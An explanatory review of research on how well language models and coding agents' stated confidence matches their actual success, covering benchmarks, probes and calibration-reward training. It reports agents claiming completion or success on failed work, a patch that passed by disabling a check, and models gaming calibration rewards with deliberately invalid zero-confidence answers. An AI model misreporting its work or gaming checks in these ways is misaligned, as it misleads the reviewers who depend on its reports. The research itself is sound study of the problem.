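Evidence on the newer models is scattered, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was close to its accuracy in two tests and well above it in two harder ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence in its judgments was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most of the models tested a month earlier were overconfident, one by 29 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave the model charts to read, and it averaged 97.9% confidence and was right 97.1% of the time. He then gave it a folder of financial documents and questions that took two to five linked look-ups. Its average confidence was still about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega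 and colleagues (2026) asked the Ultra version for its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures. It gave an average of 62% and settled 10% of them.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from zero to 51 percentage points and grew with the difficulty of the task. Stated confidence fell much more slowly than accuracy, and it did not fall at all between the charts and the documents. On the document questions, accuracy dropped from 100% with two look-ups to 67% with five, while stated confidence averaged 98%, which leaves little room for lower confidence on the hard ones. The sizes of these gaps are rough because Sánchez used only 41 document questions, and his own audit found that several of his conclusions depend on how the answers are graded.

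A good result on ConfidenceBench does not guarantee good calibration on other tests either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two top models on ConfidenceBench, averaged 97.8% confidence on the charts but was right 84.3% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. Calibration also depends on the form of the question, even within one subject. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model tested was overconfident when predicting a date or a yes-or-no outcome.

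Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an exam of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, reports some of the largest calibration errors, between 34 and 89 points. Its measure squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The Wikipedia article on the exam, a second-hand source, gives 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the two models that lead ConfidenceBench.

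Part of that difference comes from how the exam was put together. Its organisers accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand answers and gets a hundred of them wrong. On an exam made up of only those hundred questions, the model would be 90% confident and never right. Later models had no part in the selection, but they probably share many of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also raise the measured calibration error. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the exam, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points, and on the revised questions alone it fell from 74 to 45. The remaining error is still large. A similar selection effect occurs in practice when a maintainer gives an agent only the bugs that other tools have failed to fix.

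Developers publish some evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". Its card for Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A reviewer can't learn from either finding how often answers given with 80% confidence are right.

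### How the written number loses information

Experiments on small models, whose activations researchers can inspect, suggest that the numerical confidence these models state leaves out much of the information their activations contain about their own errors.

The confidence percentages that small models state are often nearly useless. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. Two of them never went below 50% across more than 500 answers. Recalibration cannot separate answers that have the same stated confidence.

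The activations hold much more information about whether an answer is right than the stated confidence does. Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares several signals in one such model, Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The spread of its token probabilities at the start of the answer scored 0.701. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to predict whether an answer is right, scored 0.805.

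Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and fitted two probes to each model's activations. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Each probe identifies a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the activations associated with high stated confidence are almost unrelated to those associated with correct answers.

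Two single directions can be at right angles even if the model stores accuracy and confidence in overlapping ways across many directions, so the researchers found ten directions for each and compared the two sets. The sets were almost as far apart as randomly chosen sets.

They also showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. Pushing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along it raised the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 18%. When they used the accuracy probe to decide how far to push on each question, the ECE of the three models fell from 15–36 points to 3–11 points, so the activations evidently already contained the information needed for a better confidence number.

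The relation between confidence and accuracy also depends on the task in the prompt. When the model had to give only a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy (computed in a slightly different way) agreed weakly, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When it had to give a rating and a solution together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and recommend asking for the confidence in a separate request. The name may overstate the role of reasoning, because their combined prompt puts the rating before the solution, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Setting both tasks seems to be enough to disturb the rating.

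It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Claude Opus 4.6 beat a constant 76% by a wide margin on ConfidenceBench, which it could not have done if its stated confidence were unrelated to its accuracy. Cacioli also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, gave a graded range of confidences. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence of 98% on the document questions closely resembles the near-ceiling answers of the small models.

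### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

If the written number is only loosely tied to the internal signal, one might expect it to shift with every change in the prompt. Small changes of wording turn out to matter very little. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, gave 11 models ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Where the answer kept its meaning, the verbalized confidence typically varied by only one or two points on the two question sets they report most fully. (This is less impressive than it sounds for any model that writes 95% nearly every time.)

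Larger changes can matter a great deal. When Cacioli replaced the percentage with a choice of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven small models stopped answering the trivia questions properly and their accuracy fell below 5%. One badly worded prompt probably caused this, because it asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct before the model had given an answer. The Qwen3-4B experiment described earlier is better evidence that the format of the answer changes the confidence a model states.

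More worryingly, Xia and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence also hardly changes when its answer changes. They had each model answer the same question ten times and compared the confidence it stated for each answer. Confidence differed between answers with different meanings by only 3 to 7 points more than between answers with the same meaning, although two conflicting answers to a factual question can rarely both be right. The stated confidence seems to reflect the question more than the answer.

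The usual scores can fail to show that a confidence estimate ignores the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built an estimator that knows how hard each question is but ignores the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look excellent in any benchmark. A reviewer could use this estimator's confidence to decide which bug reports need the closest attention, but not to choose between two patches for the same bug, because both would have the same confidence. The models tested were mostly older ones, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and the newest may behave differently, but the check is easy to repeat because it needs no answer key.

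### What short questions leave out

A quiz answer either matches the key or doesn't, but a patch or a proof can be nearly finished, or correct in a way that nobody wanted. A good score on a quiz doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is reliable in those cases.

The conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues tested a model's stated confidence on longer work. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the other 87, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem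 a 50% chance.

The stated confidences were much better for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, than for predicting how many would be solved. The 17 problems given 75% or more yielded four solutions, and the other 70 yielded five. A mathematician could sensibly use the list to decide where to start, but not to estimate how many results to expect.

The test also showed why the model failed, which a quiz would not have done. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction, which turns the problem into a simpler one, for a complete proof. The one problem to which it gave 90% confidence came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. Two other solutions were correct for the problem as written, but only because the write-up had mistakenly left out a condition, much as the SymPy patch passed its tests by switching off the check. The researchers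 did not count those two as successes. An agent fixing software can also wrongly assume that the last step will be easy, or meet only the letter of the task.

The forecast also refers to a different event. In ConfidenceBench, models state the chance that a finished answer is right, while in the conjecture study they state the chance that work not yet begun will succeed, which depends on how much time and computing power they will get. Khaitan and colleagues set no fixed budget, so their 10% is the result of one campaign, not a general success rate.

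Long tasks also produce evidence slowly. ConfidenceBench collected 600 responses from each model, while three weeks of mathematics gave 87 outcomes for one model. Those outcomes were not all independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Software tasks are a practical compromise, since they take an agent much longer than a quiz question but tests can still mark the result automatically.

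## Tests of coding agents that predict their own success

In February 2026 Jean Kaddour and colleagues used software tasks to test how well agents predict their own success, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which the average task needs changes to 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success:

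- before the work, from the task description and the existing code
- during the work, from the record of the run at 25, 50 and 75% of its steps
- after the work, from the task description and the finished patch
- after the work, with an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number

The estimating agents could read and search the code but not change it, which kept them from seeing the test results. When they judged finished work, they were in the same position as a reviewer who reads a patch without running it.

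### Estimates against results

The table shows the results for estimates made before and after the work. Where the researchers published only the gap between the average estimate and the success rate, the table gives the average estimate as the success rate plus that gap.

| Model and success rate | When it estimated | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
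| | After the patch | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After a bug hunt | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After the patch | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After a bug hunt | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After the patch | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After a bug hunt | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

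Every average is far too high. Predicting 50% on every task would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the score in any of the nine rows. The errors are also mostly overestimates, which are worse for a reviewer than underestimates when a bad patch does serious harm. Across all models and methods, the agents gave a 70% or higher chance of success to 62% of the attempts that failed, but a chance below 30% to only 11% of those that succeeded.

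Favouritism towards a model's own work can't be the main cause of the high estimates. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, Gemini gave GPT-5.2-Codex's patches a 91% chance of success on average and its own 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex did rate its own patches higher, at 74% on average compared with 51% for Gemini's.

Other researchers found the same overconfidence with other models and tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python problems before attempting them, and every model predicted too many successes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five agent benchmarks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66.

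Agents can also be too pessimistic. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to predict how long a task would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long.

### Before and after the patch exists

In one of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, seeing the finished patch made the agent's estimate worse, even though it could then examine the actual work. The task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success. It said the biggest risk was getting the setting's exact name in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, wrong, because it had no outside reference to check. After the work, it gave an 82% chance to a patch that added the setting, restricted it to the right software version and looked sensible throughout, but the patch failed.

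The patch looked like a competent answer to the task, but whether the name was right depended on a fact outside the code, so reading the patch could not resolve the original doubt. The 82% estimate was based on the quality of the code. A reviewer can make the same mistake of judging the patch by how good the code looks, and the 45% estimate with its reason would have been more useful to them than the 82%.

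Kaddour and colleagues suggest that estimates made before the work generally discriminate better between success and failure than estimates made after it, because AUROC was higher before the work for all three models. For GPT, AUROC was 0.62 before (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70). For Claude, it was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). This evidence is thin, because with only 22 to 35 successes per model, differences of this size could easily be chance. In the full text, they write that early estimates "tend" to discriminate better, but the abstract in the ICLR conference listing omits that qualification.

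Barkan and colleagues found no such advantage. They had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. They asked for an estimate after every tool call (each command or file operation the agent carries out) and again after the model submitted its answer. For four of the ten models, the final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first. A reviewer therefore has no good reason to prefer an early estimate to a late one, though if the two differ greatly, as in the qutebrowser case, it is worth asking what new evidence justified the change.

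### Confidence during the run

During the SWE-bench Pro runs, the agents' estimates of success fell whether or not the run was going wrong, so a supervisor could not rely on a falling estimate to decide which runs to stop early. The average estimate for runs that eventually succeeded stayed within five percentage points of the average for runs that failed. At 25, 50 and 75% of the way through, Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 80% to 67%. Confidence declined in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's.

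Claude's estimate of its own success fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so a supervisor who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would, if anything, have tended to stop the successful ones. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Its average estimate had moved closer to the success rate without the estimates getting any better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Gemini's estimates did get somewhat better at this, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

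Barkan and colleagues saw nearly the opposite on SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Then their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level.

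The two teams asked different agents different questions, which may explain why their results conflict. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own run. Kaddour and colleagues asked for an assessment of a partial run, using a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, and a longer record contains more false starts to notice. Neither team tested this explanation, but reviewers would be unwise to treat a rise or fall in confidence as a warning before they know how the agent's estimates usually move.

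*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why doubt in the middle of a run can mean little. The agent may be reporting its confidence in a search strategy that it is about to abandon. The study tested five open-weight models (models whose developers publish the parameters) on research questions that need long web searches. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, as it tried one clue after another. It then abandoned that approach, combined the clues and found the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%.

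Halfway through these research runs, no measure of uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the last step, the agents' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Flagging every final answer with less than 90% confidence catches 76% of all errors, and 88% of the flagged answers are wrong. Stated confidence was still too high, averaging 65% at the last step with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. The same researchers found that restarting a run after a doubtful final answer gave better results than interrupting it when confidence dropped.

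Confidence midway through a run was more useful on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For three models, AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that a coding agent changes direction less often because its earlier commands have already altered files, so its confidence partway through reflects work that will remain in the final result. This fits their count of direction changes but doesn't explain why the SWE-bench Pro estimates were much less informative.

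### Telling the agent to look for bugs

The simplest remedy that Kaddour and colleagues tried was to tell the estimating agent to look for bugs. One task concerned Open Library, an online book catalogue, whose search results left out an identifier. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. Under the ordinary instruction, the agent noted that the new line matched the existing ones and estimated an 85% chance that the patch would work. Under the instruction to look for bugs, it followed the data further and found that the function that builds the output would still drop the identifier. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

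Across all tasks, the instruction lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. The share of failed patches that were given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The estimates were still 20 to 40 percentage points too high on average. Each estimate cost $0.52 instead of $0.23 because the agent took almost twice as many steps, but the extra $0.29 is small if a bad patch would take up an hour of someone's time.

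A lower number isn't necessarily a better-informed one, however. When only a quarter or a third of patches work, any instruction that makes the agent gloomier will improve its calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that passed and for patches that failed:

| Model | Fall for patches that passed | Fall for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
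| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

After looking for bugs, GPT lowered its estimates of success for good and bad patches alike, so the search gave the reviewer no new information about which patches to distrust. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the bad patches, which suggests that they found some real faults. Both differences could be due to chance, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.09.

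The instruction also made the models disagree more. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome (pass or fail) on 87% of tasks and were right on only 13% of those. After hunting for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. A reviewer who took unanimous approval from the three models as strong evidence would have been badly misled.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) adds structure to the search for faults. A model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It attaches evidence from the record of the run to each claim and marks the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. A model then estimates the probability of each claim separately, and their product is the estimated probability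 that the agent succeeded. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent given the record, which will often be only roughly true.

On software, office and general-skills tasks attempted by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, this method had a lower ECE and Brier score than simply asking for a number. Its best version costs $0.04 to $0.07 per estimate. The list of claims may be more useful to a reviewer than the final probability. For example, if the agent gave up on running the project's tests because a package would not install, the list shows that nobody has verified that there are no new defects, and the reviewer knows what to run.

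### What recalibration repairs

For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple correction produced much better calibration than the bug hunt. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates made after the patch, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Platt scaling keeps the order of the estimates as long as higher estimates go with more successes, so the AUROC would have stayed at about 0.58. The corrected estimates were accurate on average but still of little use to reviewers deciding which patch to check.

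A rough calculation shows how little these estimates would help a reviewer, even after perfect recalibration. Suppose the estimates for good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.58. With a success rate of 35%, about two thirds of the recalibrated estimates would lie between 28% and 42%. A reviewer with time to check the 20 least promising patches out of 100 would find about 15 failures, compared with 13 in a random 20. With the figures used earlier, checking is worthwhile when the chance of success is between 20% and 95%, so the reviewer would check nearly every patch anyway.

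The ECE of 0.01 also probably understates the error on new tasks. Kaddour and colleagues do not say which tasks they used to fit the correction and which to test it. Platt scaling makes the average estimate match the success rate on the tasks used to fit it, so when the corrected estimates are close together, the ECE on those tasks is low almost automatically. If they had fitted the correction on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would have differed by about 8 points on average by chance alone. The result therefore suggests that they used the same tasks for fitting and testing, perhaps in rotation. It shows that GPT's estimates contained a large constant error, but it is poor evidence of how well the correction would work on future patches.

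A correction can also go out of date when the tasks or the model change. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of 73% had to be halved to match its success rate. King and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 solved 73.9% of their tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An agent with that success rate and an average estimate of 73% would need no correction, and halving its estimate would make it far too low. A team that recalibrates an agent needs recent outcomes from its own work, and enough of them to notice when the success rate changes.

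Recalibration is more useful when the original estimates already separate good work from bad. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a language model judged finished SWE-bench Verified runs by four models. For one of the four, the judge's scores ranked the runs usefully (AUROC 0.74) but were badly calibrated (ECE 0.45). Recalibrating those scores would give a reviewer believable probabilities that differ meaningfully between runs. For GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-bench Pro, the recalibrated probabilities would differ little.

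An agent can also see its own record directly. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for solving a coding problem and costing $1 for failing. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models could see their previous results. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

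Sonnet became more cautious, but its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling which problems it could solve. Its stated probabilities stayed too high even though its decisions became much more sensible. In this experiment, a reviewer would have learned more from which contracts Sonnet declined than from its stated confidence.

### Why some tests find better discrimination

The judge in *Confidence Comes from Experience* had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.83, depending on which model did the work. A second method, which looks up the outcomes of similar past tasks, reached 0.78 to 0.85. Both ranges are far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found after the patch, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

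Part of the difference may come from what information the agents had. Kaddour's estimating agent saw a finished patch but not the work that led to it, while the agents in *Last Step Matters* had just run the commands themselves. The mix of tasks probably matters too, since an agent can get a high AUROC just by recognising which tasks are hard, as Xia and colleagues' simulated estimator did.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested a small model trained to predict its own outcomes. From its first step, the agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A predictor that used only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, as good as or better than the agent's confidence in two of the three environments.

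Some agents hedge instead of overclaiming, which can be just as uninformative. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent read a data analysis and estimate how often a repeat with slightly different reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Most of its estimates were between 30 and 70 out of 100. Their rank correlation with the actual frequencies was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when the data did not.

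### When the agent only says that it has finished

Many agents give no probability and end with a report that the work is complete. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, labelled 2,157 of these final reports. Agents claimed completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed the hidden tests, but also in 52% of those that failed. If half of all steps pass, such a report raises the chance that a step passed from 50% to only 58%.

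Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps and reported 26% of those failures as complete, so it wrongly reported about 11% of all its steps as complete. Grok 4.7 failed 86% of its steps and reported 82% of those failures as complete, or about 71% of all its steps. A reviewer can reasonably give more weight to Opus's report that a step is complete than to Grok's, but not enough to skip checking important work.

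If a coding agent chooses or writes its own tests, its report that they all pass is weak evidence that the code works unless the reviewer knows what the tests cover. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, Claude Fable 5.1 was building the part of a browser that lays out web pages. Its code passed all the public tests but gave some elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) compares runs on the same task by whether the agent's last test of its own work passed. The hidden tests for the new feature passed 52.9% of the time after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

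False reports of success are also common outside programming. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, the lowest rate of any model, and a preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, the highest. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs, where only the agent could change the records, but in 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The kinds of task differ in other ways too, but the large drop suggests that an agent is much less likely to claim a false success when someone else can see whether the work is done.

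## Training experiments that reward accurate confidence

Coding agents may overstate their chances of success partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. For mathematics and code, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores 0.02 on average, which is more than the 0 for "I don't know". Stated confidence does not affect the score, so a right answer gets 1 whether the model claims to be 55% or 99% sure.

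### Why guessing and sounding sure pay off

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about benchmarks. Most influential benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that admits ignorance ranks below an equally knowledgeable one that guesses. Developers who care about rankings then have a reason to prefer the guesser. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions name a confidence target t and that each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

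p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a target of 80% a wrong answer costs 4 points, the same ratio of loss to gain as in the earlier patch example. This rule would teach a model when to answer, but a right answer would still earn the same at 81% confidence as at 99%.

Developers also train chat models on human preferences, usually through a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would choose. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that the people who supply these preferences are biased against answers that express uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models favour answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Neither result shows how much of a current model's overconfidence comes from preference training.

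In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with a reward based only on whether its answers were right. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The ECE fell because the model was right more often, not because it became less confident. After training, it gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90 and 100%. On six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The AUROC was 0.50 both on HotpotQA and on the other sets, so the stated confidence did not help identify wrong answers.

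### A reward that includes the confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counts. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores -0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores -0.01.

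One might worry that a model would learn to give answers it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence, and so avoid the penalty. The average reward shows why this does not pay. For an answer with chance p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the earlier discussion of proper scoring rules. Subtracting it from p gives

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is therefore q = p, and an honest report earns p² on average. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64, one with a 60% chance earns 0.36, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately.

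The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here. It penalizes a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q), so an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An honest answer therefore beats a deliberately wrong one only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger bonus for right answers would lower that threshold, but some honest answers would still score worse than a deliberately wrong one, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

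Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next, or could give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Under the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, which produced 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE. Under the Brier version, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse this way and reached 59.5% accuracy. But when the reward there was for calibration alone, with no credit for right answers, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

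### What RLCR achieved

Each training question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third lacked one, and a third had both, so the model could not answer many of them reliably. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model given ordinary training. Its ECE was 0.03 rather than 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.69 rather than 0.50.

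Its Brier score was 0.21, while a forecaster who wrote 62% on every answer would score 0.24, so the trained confidences improved on a constant by only about a tenth. They were very well calibrated on average, as the ECE shows, but moderately useful for deciding which answers to check.

On the six unfamiliar question sets, the average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. That is still too high for a reviewer to rely on the model's confidence and safely merge a proposal unchecked. ECE also varied widely between sets. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model was right 61% of the time with an ECE of 0.06. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was right 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.34. On unfamiliar sets, the model's confidences in different answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

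For a team that can recalibrate on its own past outcomes, the rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in ECE. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.68. The model's confidence therefore tends to be higher when its answer is correct, and recalibration can use that difference to produce more informative probabilities.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. Training a model to answer or abstain, with half a point for "I don't know", left the ECE at 0.31, because the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above 50%.

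A separate model trained to predict which answers are right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. In the experiment that trained on mathematics, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. In both cases it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running a second large model.

### Reruns by other groups

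Four other groups have since rerun RLCR to compare it with their own methods: Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026); Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026); Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026); and Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026). In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ordinary right-or-wrong training and the second is for RLCR. Familiar tasks are the kind used in training.

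| Experiment | Model | Accuracy, familiar tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
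| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.32 → 0.23 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 | 0.34 → 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
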